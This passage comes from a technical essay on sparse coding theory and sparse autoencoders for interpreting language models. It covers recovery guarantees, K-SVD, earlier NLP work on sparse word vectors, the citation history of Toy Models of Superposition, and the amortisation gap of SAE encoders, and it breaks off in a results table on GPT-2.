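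The first step of OMP shows where the limit comes from. Suppose all atoms have length one, five are active with $\mu = 0.1$, and the largest activity is 1. The most active atom overlaps with $x$ by at least $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, because each of the other four can cancel at most 0.1. An inactive atom can pick up at most 0.1 from each of the five, or 0.5 in total. OMP therefore chooses an active atom, and the same argument works at every later step. With six active atoms, the most active one is only guaranteed an overlap of 0.5, while an inactive atom can reach up to 0.6, so OMP could choose an inactive atom.

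In a large overcomplete dictionary, $\mu$ cannot be smaller than about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, that minimum is 1/64, so even with the best possible dictionary the guarantee covers only about 32 active atoms.

Noise reduces these numbers further. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, warn that finding sparse codes is in general unstable when the data are noisy. They proved that the error stays in proportion to the noise if the code is sparse enough and the atoms overlap little enough. As Bruckstein and colleagues present the results, the limit for L1 minimisation halves, to 2.75 for $\mu = 0.1$, which means two active atoms. For OMP to find the right atoms, the limit falls by

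$$\frac{\delta}{\mu \, z_{\min}},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the noise and $z_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero activity. If the noise is a fifth of that smallest activity, the limit drops from 5.5 to 3.5, or from five atoms to three.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The coherence theorems describe the worst case. They hold for every sufficiently sparse code, including the hardest to recover, and $\mu$ depends only on the most correlated pair of atoms. Typical codes are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, generated random sparse codes, and tried to recover them, with 100 trials for each number of active atoms. The dictionary had $\mu = 0.424$, so the theorems guaranteed recovery with only one active atom, but both OMP and L1 minimisation succeeded with up to 26. The sparsest code was unique for up to 50 active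 atoms, but above 26 the algorithms could not be relied on to find it.

Compressed sensing gets past the coherence limit by using random matrices. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing* (2006), showed that someone can reconstruct certain natural classes of signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries. In the form that Hillar and Sommer give, recovering $k$ active entries out of $n$ requires a number of dimensions

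$$d \geq C k \log(n/k),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$, $n$ or $k$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the right-hand side is $10 \times \ln(1{,}000) \approx 69$, before multiplying by the constant. The required dimension therefore depends mainly on how many entries are active at once, and only weakly on how many exist.

This is a large improvement on what coherence can guarantee:

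| Active atoms, out of 10,000 | $k \ln(n/k)$, before the constant | Dimensions needed for the coherence guarantee, with ideally spread atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | at least 349 |
| 100 | 461 | nearly 8,000 |

The coherence requirement grows roughly with the square of $k$ until $d$ gets close to $n$. The bound for random matrices interested people studying superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls closely related to compressed sensing. But a trained model's feature directions are not random, so the bound shows that a 4,096-dimensional layer could hold many recoverable features, not that any particular layer does. It also assumes that whoever recovers the features knows the matrix.

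### K-SVD and learning the dictionary

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) introduced *K-SVD*, one of the standard algorithms for learning the matrix. It is meant to minimise the total squared error over all the examples, with a fixed maximum number of active atoms per example. The algorithm alternates between updating the codes and updating the atoms. With the atoms fixed, a pursuit algorithm such as OMP finds a code for each example. K-SVD then improves the atoms one at a time, each together with its activities.

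To update an atom, K-SVD takes only the examples that use it and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, then directly gives the single direction, with one activity per example, that best fits what is left. Leaving out the examples that don't use the atom keeps the codes sparse, since including them would probably make the atom active in almost every example.

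The "K" in K-SVD comes from K-means, a common clustering algorithm that assigns each example to its nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its examples. K-SVD becomes K-means if every example must use exactly one atom with an activity of one.

Like K-means, K-SVD can get stuck in a local minimum, a dictionary that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Aharon and colleagues found that it helped to replace rarely used atoms, and one of any two near-duplicates, with the examples that the dictionary represented worst. They also tested K-SVD on 1,500 artificial examples in 20 dimensions, each a combination of three out of 50 known atoms, with varying amounts of noise. They report that it recovered the atoms better than two earlier algorithms. This is useful evidence, but a test on artificial data can't show that K-SVD finds the right atoms in data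 where nobody knows them.

### When is there only one right dictionary?

Good reconstruction does not prove that the atoms are right, because a different dictionary might reconstruct the data equally well. Some ambiguity is harmless, such as the order of the atoms, or their scale, since a doubled atom with halved activities contributes the same amount. Hillar and Sommer worked out conditions under which no other ambiguity remains.

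Their condition on the atoms is that two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms never give the same $x$. Equivalently, every set of $2k$ atoms must be linearly independent. The toy dictionary fails this condition for $k = 2$, as the two sums for $(2,1,1)$ showed. The data must also include examples of every combination of $k$ atoms, and $k+1$ random examples of each are enough. If both conditions hold, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with at most $k$ active atoms per example must be the original one except for the order and scale of its atoms.

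This holds for any learning algorithm, so it would apply to an SAE that met the conditions. But the guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. There are 19,600 ways to choose three atoms out of 50, so the guarantee would need 78,400 examples in the K-SVD test, which used 1,500. For 10,000 atoms with ten active, it would need about $3 \times 10^{34}$ examples, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, and far fewer may be enough.

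Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, showed that the number of examples needed can be far lower under stronger assumptions. Their dictionary has exactly as many atoms as dimensions, the data contain no noise, and each atom is active at random, independently of the others. On the order of $n \log n$ examples then determine a dictionary of $n$ atoms with high probability. For 1,000 atoms, that is about 6,900 examples, ignoring constant factors. When atoms are very rarely active, no method could do much better, since every atom has to appear at least once.

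They also designed an efficient algorithm and proved that it works. With a square dictionary, the activity of each atom is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, just like the score of a linear probe. The algorithm looks for weighted sums that are close to zero on most examples. It needs more examples, on the order of $n^2 \log^2 n$, and works when each has at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ active atoms. However, a square dictionary doesn't allow superposition, so neither result covers the case that interests most SAE researchers.

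Later theorems come closer to that case. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, allow for noise and prove that the error in the atoms grows in proportion to it. They also show that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition on the atoms if $d$ is at least $2k$. Checking the condition for a particular dictionary, however, is NP-hard. They further show that some of the original atoms may be recoverable even if the learner assumes too many, which matters for SAEs because their designers have to guess the number of features.

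In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that a modified SAE training method recovers all the features when the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures of them and meet some further conditions. They based their statistical model on earlier dictionary learning papers, including work by Spielman and colleagues, so in this case interpretability researchers used the older theory as well as citing it.

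### Where activation vectors may break the assumptions

All of these theorems assume that the data are sums of a few atoms, perhaps with some noise. There is some evidence that neural network representations are additive. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. They report the same pattern across ten examples, which is a small sample. Additivity is also a weaker property than being a sum of only a few atoms.

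Exact sparsity is harder to defend. Bruckstein and colleagues remark that real data rarely have codes with many strict zeros, and a few large activities among many small ones is more realistic. The small ones act as noise. For example, a hundred background features in perpendicular directions, each with an activity of 0.05, add up to noise of size 0.5. If the large activities are all at least 1 and $\mu = 0.1$, the limit for OMP falls from 5.5 to 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. OMP might still work, as it did far beyond its guarantee on the random dictionary.

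Hierarchies cause a different problem, because they make the wrong dictionary score better than the right one. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary no feature is active only when another one is. For example, a model might have one direction for base64, a way of writing files as text, and a perpendicular direction for digits in base64. The base64 feature is active whenever the digit feature is. If both have an activity of 1, their total activity is 2. A single atom of length one pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Replacing the digit atom with this merged atom therefore lowers the penalty without changing the error, and the base64 atom is no longer active on digits.

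Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires examples of every combination of atoms, including ones where "digits in base64" is active without "base64". An interpretability researcher who sees a general feature split into specific ones therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the general feature. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the optimality conditions on their training data, but increasingly fail them as the data become less like the training data.

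Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activation vectors for days, ages, temperatures and colours lie along curved shapes in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. When they gradually moved the activation vector from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shapes seem to affect what the model does.

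An SAE can describe a curve with a small group of atoms that together span the space around it, or with many atoms that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues use the classical coherence condition, in the equivalent form $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, to show when an idealised sparse decoder describes the curve with the small group. They found that trained SAEs mix the two approaches. Covering a curve with many atoms also weakens the classical guarantee, because neighbouring atoms overlap heavily. Two atoms ten degrees apart have an overlap of 0.98, and one such pair reduces the guarantee for the entire dictionary to a single active atom.

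The uniqueness theorems suggest a practical check, which is to train two SAEs on the same activation vectors from different random starting points. If the theorems' conditions held and training reached the best solution, both SAEs would learn the same atoms, apart from order and scale. Chen and colleagues note that SAEs which keep only the $k$ largest activities can learn quite different features from different starting points. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts alone can cause this, since many sets of atoms cover a curve equally well. But training may also have stopped at different local minima, as K-SVD can, so we can't tell from a disagreement between two SAEs which assumption failed.

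## Who first used sparse coding to interpret language representations, and were they credited?

NLP researchers used sparse coding to interpret language representations about ten years before mechanistic interpretability researchers took it up. They started with word vectors, and by 2021 they had applied it to a transformer. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, from September 2022, cited none of this work. A revised version cites some of it, but both versions carry the same date, so a reader today can easily assume the citations were always there.

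### Sparse word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents one word. It stays the same wherever the word appears, unlike an activation vector, which depends on the context. Popular methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn word vectors based on which words occur near one another in a large collection of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, but people can rarely interpret a single number in the list.

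Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, factorised a table of word co-occurrences into sparse vectors with no negative entries. This resembles how people describe things, since they usually name the features a thing has rather than those it lacks. *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2014) also started from co-occurrence statistics, and arranged the dimensions from coarse to fine. Both projects built interpretable vectors from scratch, so they are precedents for the aim of SAE research more than for its method, which decomposes the vectors of an existing model.

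In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to existing word vectors. They used four public sets of vectors, with 48 to 300 numbers per word, and minimised the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty and a small penalty on the size of the atoms. The new codes were 10 to 20 times as long as the original vectors, and more than 90% of their entries were zero. On seven standard tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, the codes scored 4.2 points higher on average than the original vectors.

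To find out whether people could interpret the new dimensions, they ran a word intrusion test, as Murphy and colleagues had. A judge sees five words and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the words score highest on one dimension, while the intruder scores low on that dimension but high on another. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Three judges averaged 57% accuracy on the original dimensions and 71% on the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

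Faruqui and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field's work on overcomplete codes and the 2006 theorem on stable recovery by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov. Others soon built on their work. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016) compared several kinds of sparse coding, including theirs, as input for labelling words in different languages. *Word Equations* (2020) used other words and some grammatical markers as the atoms. For example, it represented "carbon" as 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil", plus or minus eighteen other terms.

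### Word senses in superposition

The closest precedent for the idea of superposition, and for the name, is Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. The word "tie" has a single vector but can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They proposed that its vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

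$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{match}} + \dots$$

They proved this for a simplified statistical model of text in which a word's vector is the average of the vectors around it, up to a fixed linear transformation. The average over all the contexts of "tie" combines the averages over its clothing contexts and its sporting contexts, each weighted by that meaning's share of occurrences. If "tie" had its clothing meaning 300 times and its sporting meaning 100 times, the weights would be 3/4 and 1/4.

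Real word vectors come from more complicated training, so Arora and colleagues also tested the prediction on artificial ambiguous words. They chose random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and learned a vector for it. With 1,000 pairs and GloVe vectors, the cosine similarity between the learned vector and the predicted mixture averaged 0.91. It was still 0.77 when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

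The equation alone doesn't determine a word's meanings, because a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by requiring words to share atoms. They ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. The words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" were about clothing, sports leagues, drawn scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the opera-singer atom was a mistake, and wrote that the algorithm often gets the last atom or two wrong.

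They also ran K-SVD from several random starting points, and a large fraction of the atoms from one run very closely matched atoms from another. Comparing runs this way is essentially the check that the uniqueness theorems suggest for SAEs, and the result was encouraging.

In a final test, the algorithm received an ambiguous word and 20 groups of eight related words, and had to pick the groups that described the word's meanings. For "bat", one correct group included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave", and another included "cricket" and "ball". When it chose four groups, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true meanings. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. But the 2,000 atoms were too coarse to separate all the meanings on their own, so the algorithm also used the original word vector.

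Arora's superposition differs somewhat from the kind that now interests interpretability researchers. The meanings of "tie" share a vector because the word has only one, and they seldom apply at the same time. A transformer instead computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word and may represent several features of that occurrence at once. But if the 2,000 atoms are real features of a 300-dimensional space, Arora and colleagues had found superposition in word vectors six years before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

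### The first sparse autoencoder for word vectors

In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors. They credit the architecture to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, which added a term to the training objective to keep each hidden unit's average activity near a chosen low value. They also build on the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey (2013). *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) traces the method to the same two sources.

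SPINE's network expands 300 numbers to 1,000 hidden units and has the same basic design as the SAE that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. The main differences are that activities can't exceed 1 and that two other terms replace the L1 penalty. One penalizes units whose average activity over the vocabulary is above 0.15. That alone doesn't ensure sparsity, since a unit could be slightly active for every word. The other term adds $z(1-z)$ for each activity $z$. This is zero when $z$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes units to be fully on or off.

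Subramanian and colleagues trained on 15,000 common words and ran a larger intrusion test than Faruqui and colleagues had. They sampled 300 dimensions at random from each of the sparse representations and put each question to three paid workers. The figures are the percentage of intruders that the workers found:

| Starting vectors | Original dimensions | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
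| GloVe | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| word2vec | 26 | 42 | 75 |

This is a large improvement, though the middle column is far below the 71% that Faruqui and colleagues had reported for their own method. They had tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, which may explain part of the gap. Interpretability scores, including those for SAE features, depend heavily on which dimensions or features the judges see.

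They also tried the L1 penalty, but to get equally coherent dimensions they had to make it so strong that reconstruction suffered. At the same reconstruction error, their own two terms scored higher on an automatic measure of coherence. A researcher planning an SAE in 2022 could have learned from this that L1 was not the only option, or obviously the best one, although a result on 15,000 word vectors might not hold for billions of activation vectors.

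### From word vectors to a transformer

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to activation vectors instead of word vectors. They studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and described each of its activation vectors as a "sparse linear superposition" of atoms. One of Yun's co-authors was Bruno Olshausen, who had worked on the 1996 study of photographs. Yun and colleagues cited Faruqui and Arora for using dictionary learning on word vectors.

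They wanted a tool that could find properties nobody had thought to look for. They argued that a probe can only test for a property the researcher has already chosen, and that the usual properties, such as parts of speech, were too simple to show what a transformer can do. They learned a single overcomplete dictionary for all the layers, because each layer adds its output to that of the earlier layers. They found the activities for each vector with a standard optimisation algorithm instead of an encoder. To interpret an atom, they looked at the 1,000 positions where it was most active in a given layer.

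One atom came to stand for "left" in the sense of "departed". In the input layer, it responded equally to other uses of the word, such as "left hand". By layer 4, all its top examples had that meaning. Other atoms responded to strings of adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". The conversion atom responded to the full pattern only in layer 8, but in layers 4 and 6 it already responded to parts of it, such as brackets and numbers.

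Yun and colleagues checked the "left" atom against texts in which people had labelled every word's part of speech. A classifier using only this atom's activity in layer 4 could tell the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.) A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and a simpler tagger 94.1. The comparison favours their classifier, which handled only one word, while the taggers had to handle all of them. They also presented only one atom, which they chose themselves. Even so, the result shows that dictionary learning without labels had found an interpretable direction inside a transformer eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

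### Two versions of *Toy Models of Superposition*

The original version of *Toy Models of Superposition* has 57 references, none of them to Murphy, Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian or Yun, or to K-SVD. Elhage and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and Donoho's on compressed sensing, and they wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They also recognised that finding the features of a trained model was "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", but they did not mention that anyone had tried this on language.

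They named two origins for the idea of superposition in neural networks. One was *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues that proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. The other was a 2019 paper by Cheung and colleagues on storing several models in one set of weights, which is a different, loosely related idea. For polysemantic neurons themselves, they cited *Feature Visualization*, which Olah co-wrote in 2017. Olshausen co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the BERT study, but the original reference list omits the BERT study, even though it was on the same topic as their own work.

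In the revised version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues now write that the earliest reference to superposition they know of is Arora's work on word senses, and that Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of vectors. They added a section on sparse coding that covers Olshausen's early work, K-SVD and a textbook by Michael Elad. They thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing them to "valuable related work we originally missed". People who complain about rediscovery usually don't acknowledge that Elhage and colleagues admitted and corrected this mistake.

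Goh had co-written *Zoom In*, so he probably knew of Arora's atoms, but the draft of the original paper on which he gave detailed feedback didn't mention them. Copies of the original are still in circulation, so two people can read what seems to be the same paper and find different accounts of who had the idea.

### How many features can fit?

Elhage and colleagues cited and used an older result. To recover $k$ active features out of $n$, the number of dimensions $d$ must be at least a constant times $k \log(n/k)$. If $k$ stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which would make it hard to list all the features of a model.

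They pointed out that $k$ does not stay fixed in their setting. Each feature is active with some probability $p$, independently of how many others there are. With $p = 1/1{,}000$, a model with 10,000 features has about 10 active at a time, and one with 100,000 features has about 100. Substituting $k = pn$ into the bound gives

$$d \geq C\,p\,n \ln(1/p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \leq \frac{d}{C\,p \ln(1/p)}.$$

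For a given $p$, the limit on the number of features is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubles it. How many features fit into each dimension depends on how rare they are:

| Chance that a feature is active | Limit on features per dimension, before the constant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 145 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 72,000 |

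Elhage and colleagues welcomed the linear growth but noted that the limit rises quickly as features become rarer. Rare features matter for language models, which contain information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. If larger models mostly add rarer features, $p$ falls as $d$ grows, and the number of features could still grow much faster than the number of dimensions.

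To apply the bound, they had to show that a network which recovers its features accurately can serve as a compressed sensing algorithm. They run the network, keep its $k$ largest outputs, and adjust these to match the compressed vector exactly. A 2010 theorem by Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff then gives the minimum number of dimensions. The argument also requires the network's weights to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector. Trained toy models often don't represent some features at all, which breaks this condition, and a real model might represent more features but recover them less accurately. The result is best read as a limit on how much a network can store accurately.

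The original version of the paper already included this part. Elhage and colleagues had also discussed their results with Piotr Indyk, who helped prove the 2010 theorem. The anonymous complaint that Anthropic should talk to academics who had spent years on compressed sensing was therefore at least partly unfair.

### Is superposition just entanglement?

In his 2023 post on blind spots in safety research, Stephen Casper objected to renamed concepts as well as missing citations. He argued that polysemanticity and superposition restate what other researchers already called entanglement. Disentanglement researchers try to train models in which each dimension corresponds to one factor in the data. In a model that generates faces, for instance, one number might control the lighting and another the angle of the head.

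The original version of *Toy Models of Superposition* already had a section on disentanglement, which suggested that superposition might be a major reason why it is difficult. In the revised version, Elhage and colleagues also argue that disentanglement research and mechanistic interpretability address different questions. The models in disentanglement research usually have no preferred directions, since rotating the whole space would leave them equally good, and the goal is to make the features line up with the dimensions. Neurons already have preferred directions because each one applies its own nonlinear function, and many of them respond to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons are then an anomaly, and superposition is one proposed explanation.

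A small example shows how entanglement differs from superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one as $(1,1)$ and the other as $(1,-1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and the features could naturally be called entangled. But the two directions are perpendicular, so rotating the space by 45 degrees gives each feature its own dimension. No rotation can do that for four features in three dimensions. Casper's charge is therefore fair for polysemanticity, which entanglement describes quite well, but weaker for superposition. Bricken and colleagues also treat disentanglement as a related field, but argue that looking for more features than dimensions makes the problem very different.

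The argument about preferred directions does not apply to word vectors or the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output), which Elhage and colleagues themselves list as having no preferred directions. Training an SAE on the residual stream is therefore much closer to what disentanglement researchers do, since both look for meaningful directions in such a space. The remaining difference is that disentanglement research often assumes a few important factors, while superposition requires many rare ones.

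### Who did the SAE papers credit?

*Toy Models of Superposition* brought sparse autoencoders into mechanistic interpretability. In a comment published with the paper's revised version, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, say that the paper inspired their 2022 experiments. They made artificial data from known features and found that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty learned those features almost exactly. Olshausen and Field, and later the inventors of K-SVD, had tested their algorithms in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the activation vectors of a small language model, but the results were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained.

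Bricken and colleagues credited earlier dictionary learning and Sharkey's autoencoder. They also mentioned that other researchers had independently followed up *Toy Models of Superposition* with autoencoders, which led to a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. One reason Bricken's paper credited earlier work from the start may be that Trenton Bricken, its first author, had helped point out the missing references in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

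One of Bricken and colleagues' training techniques has an older counterpart. When hidden units stopped responding to anything during training, they found that it helped to reset these units to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They present this as something they discovered along the way. In 2006, K-SVD's inventors had recommended almost the same step for rarely used atoms. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic algorithms, so they may have known of it. If they didn't, they lost at most some time, since they ended up with the technique anyway.

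Later writers have sometimes given Bricken and colleagues too much credit. A Stanford post on K-SVD credits them with first proposing dictionary learning to interpret language representations, although Yun and colleagues had applied it to BERT two and a half years earlier.

### What was new from 2022 to 2024?

The main contribution of *Toy Models of Superposition* was to show that ordinary training can produce superposition. Earlier researchers had fitted overcomplete dictionaries to finished vectors, which shows that such a description works but not that the network stores its features that way. Elhage and colleagues started from features they had defined themselves. Their network compresses a list of feature activities $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to restore it:

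$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

In one experiment, they gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

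A one-dimensional case shows why sparsity matters. Let the first feature point to $+1$ and the second to $-1$, with $b = 0$. If only the first is active, then $h = 1$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, which is correct. If both are fully active, they cancel, and the network wrongly returns zero for both. When each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, they overlap in only 1% of cases, so sharing the dimension rarely causes errors. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the effect in toy models is well supported.

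The other advances came from applying the method to transformers on a much larger scale. SPINE learned 1,000 hidden units from 15,000 word vectors, while Bricken and colleagues learned up to 131,072 features from 8 billion activation vectors. They found that features became sharper and easier to interpret with more data. They also examined how each feature affected the model's output, which gave them an independent check on what the feature meant because training had not used this information. Yun and colleagues had interpreted their atoms mainly by what activated them.

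With so many features, human judges were no longer practical. Three answers for each of 131,072 features would come to about 393,000, while Subramanian and colleagues had collected 5,400 in their whole study. Researchers therefore began using language models to label the features. One model reads the passages where a feature is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict the feature's activity on other text. This tests a label more strictly than picking out an odd word does, because a wrong or vague description leads to wrong predictions. But the scores can't be compared with intrusion test scores, so they can't show whether the features of a 2023 SAE are easier to interpret than the dimensions SPINE found in word vectors.

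## Do the older sparse coding algorithms work better than sparse autoencoders?

On artificial data with known features, the older algorithms often recover the features better than SAEs do. On real models, the two have scored about the same. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE in 2023 partly because they believed that finding the features of a model trained on varied text takes a very large dataset, which an SAE could readily handle.

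The other was their worry that iterative methods might be "too strong". They argued that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so a neural network can't be doing it. An SAE has much the same structure as a transformer's MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, so they expected it to be about as good as the model at reading features in superposition. They also reported that standard dictionary learning methods had "significant issues with overfitting".

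### One pass or many?

A classical solver finds the activities for each input by repeated correction. One common version minimises half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activity, and allows no negative activities. It starts from $z = 0$ and repeats

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z + D^{\top}(x - Dz) - \lambda\big).$$

Here $x - Dz$ is the remainder, the part of the vector that the current code does not explain. Multiplying it by $D^{\top}$ measures how much each atom overlaps with that remainder. Atoms that overlap with it become more active, and $\lambda$ keeps weak ones at zero. (If the atoms overlap heavily, the solver has to take smaller steps.) On the first pass $z$ is still zero, so the formula reduces to

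$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\top}x - \lambda).$$

This is an SAE encoder that uses the atoms as its weights and $-\lambda$ as its constant. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the standard SAE this way and gets two popular variants by changing the penalty. A penalty on the number of active features gives the JumpReLU encoder, which sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A fixed limit on that number gives the TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activities. An SAE stops after the first pass, but training can adjust the encoder's weights separately from the atoms, which makes up for some of the missing passes.

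In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun connected the two approaches by turning an iterative solver into a neural network with a fixed number of layers, one for each pass, and training it to approximate the solver's codes quickly. An SAE encoder is similar to the one-layer case. The difference between its codes and the best possible ones is called the amortisation gap, because the work of training one encoder is spread over all later inputs. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

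### Three vectors in a plane

A small example shows why one pass may not be enough. Take three features with the directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Each has length one, and they point 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. Suppose that one or two features are active at a time, each with an activity of 1. The SAE unit for the first feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, and it should output 1 for $d_1$ alone and for both pairs that include $d_1$:

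$$w \cdot d_1 + b = 1,$$
$$w \cdot d_1 + w \cdot d_2 + b = 1,$$
$$w \cdot d_1 + w \cdot d_3 + b = 1.$$

Subtracting the first line from the other two gives $w \cdot d_2 = 0$ and $w \cdot d_3 = 0$. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, so $w = 0$ and $b = 1$. The unit therefore outputs 1 for every input, even $d_2$ alone, for which it should output 0, and training cannot fix this.

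Minimising total activity does recover all six codes. Since the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three activities leaves the activation vector unchanged. For $d_1 + d_2$, the possible codes are $(1+t, 1+t, t)$, with a total of $2 + 3t$. Negative activities are not allowed, so the smallest total is at $t = 0$, which gives the correct code. If they were allowed, $-1$ times $d_3$ would give the same vector with a total absolute activity of only 1, so minimising would choose the wrong code.

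With unequal activities, one pass can miss a feature altogether. Let $x = 3d_1 + d_2$, and run the solver with $\lambda$ close to zero:

| Pass | Activities of the three features |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2.5, 0.75, 0) |
| 3 | (2.875, 0.75, 0) |
| 4 | (2.875, 0.94, 0) |
| Limit | (3, 1, 0) |

The strong first feature points partly away from the second, so the second feature's overlap with $x$ is $-0.5$ and the first pass leaves it at zero. It becomes active only after the solver has subtracted most of the first feature. Different encoder weights could detect the second feature here but would fail on other inputs. The second feature should be active everywhere within 120 degrees of $d_2$, which is two thirds of the plane. A ReLU unit switches on across a straight line, and the edge of that region is not straight.

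### How large is the gap?

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, no encoder with a single linear layer and a ReLU returns the right code for every sparse input, even when compressed sensing guarantees that the right code can be found. But this is a worst-case result, and earlier theorems they discuss show that such an encoder can succeed on most randomly drawn codes if its weights start close to the right dictionary.

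To measure the gap, they made artificial data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. They matched each learned feature to a true one, then scored each method by the correlation between the true codes (how active each feature was) and the codes it found. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary. When the methods were given the correct dictionary, the SAE still did worst. Optimising the SAE's codes further for each input gave the best result, so its encoder caused at least part of the gap.

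They then trained three encoders on activation vectors from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each learned 16,896 features from 406 million tokens. Language models described 500 randomly chosen features per method, and the interpretability score measures how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Median interpretability score (F1) |
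|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| Network with one extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

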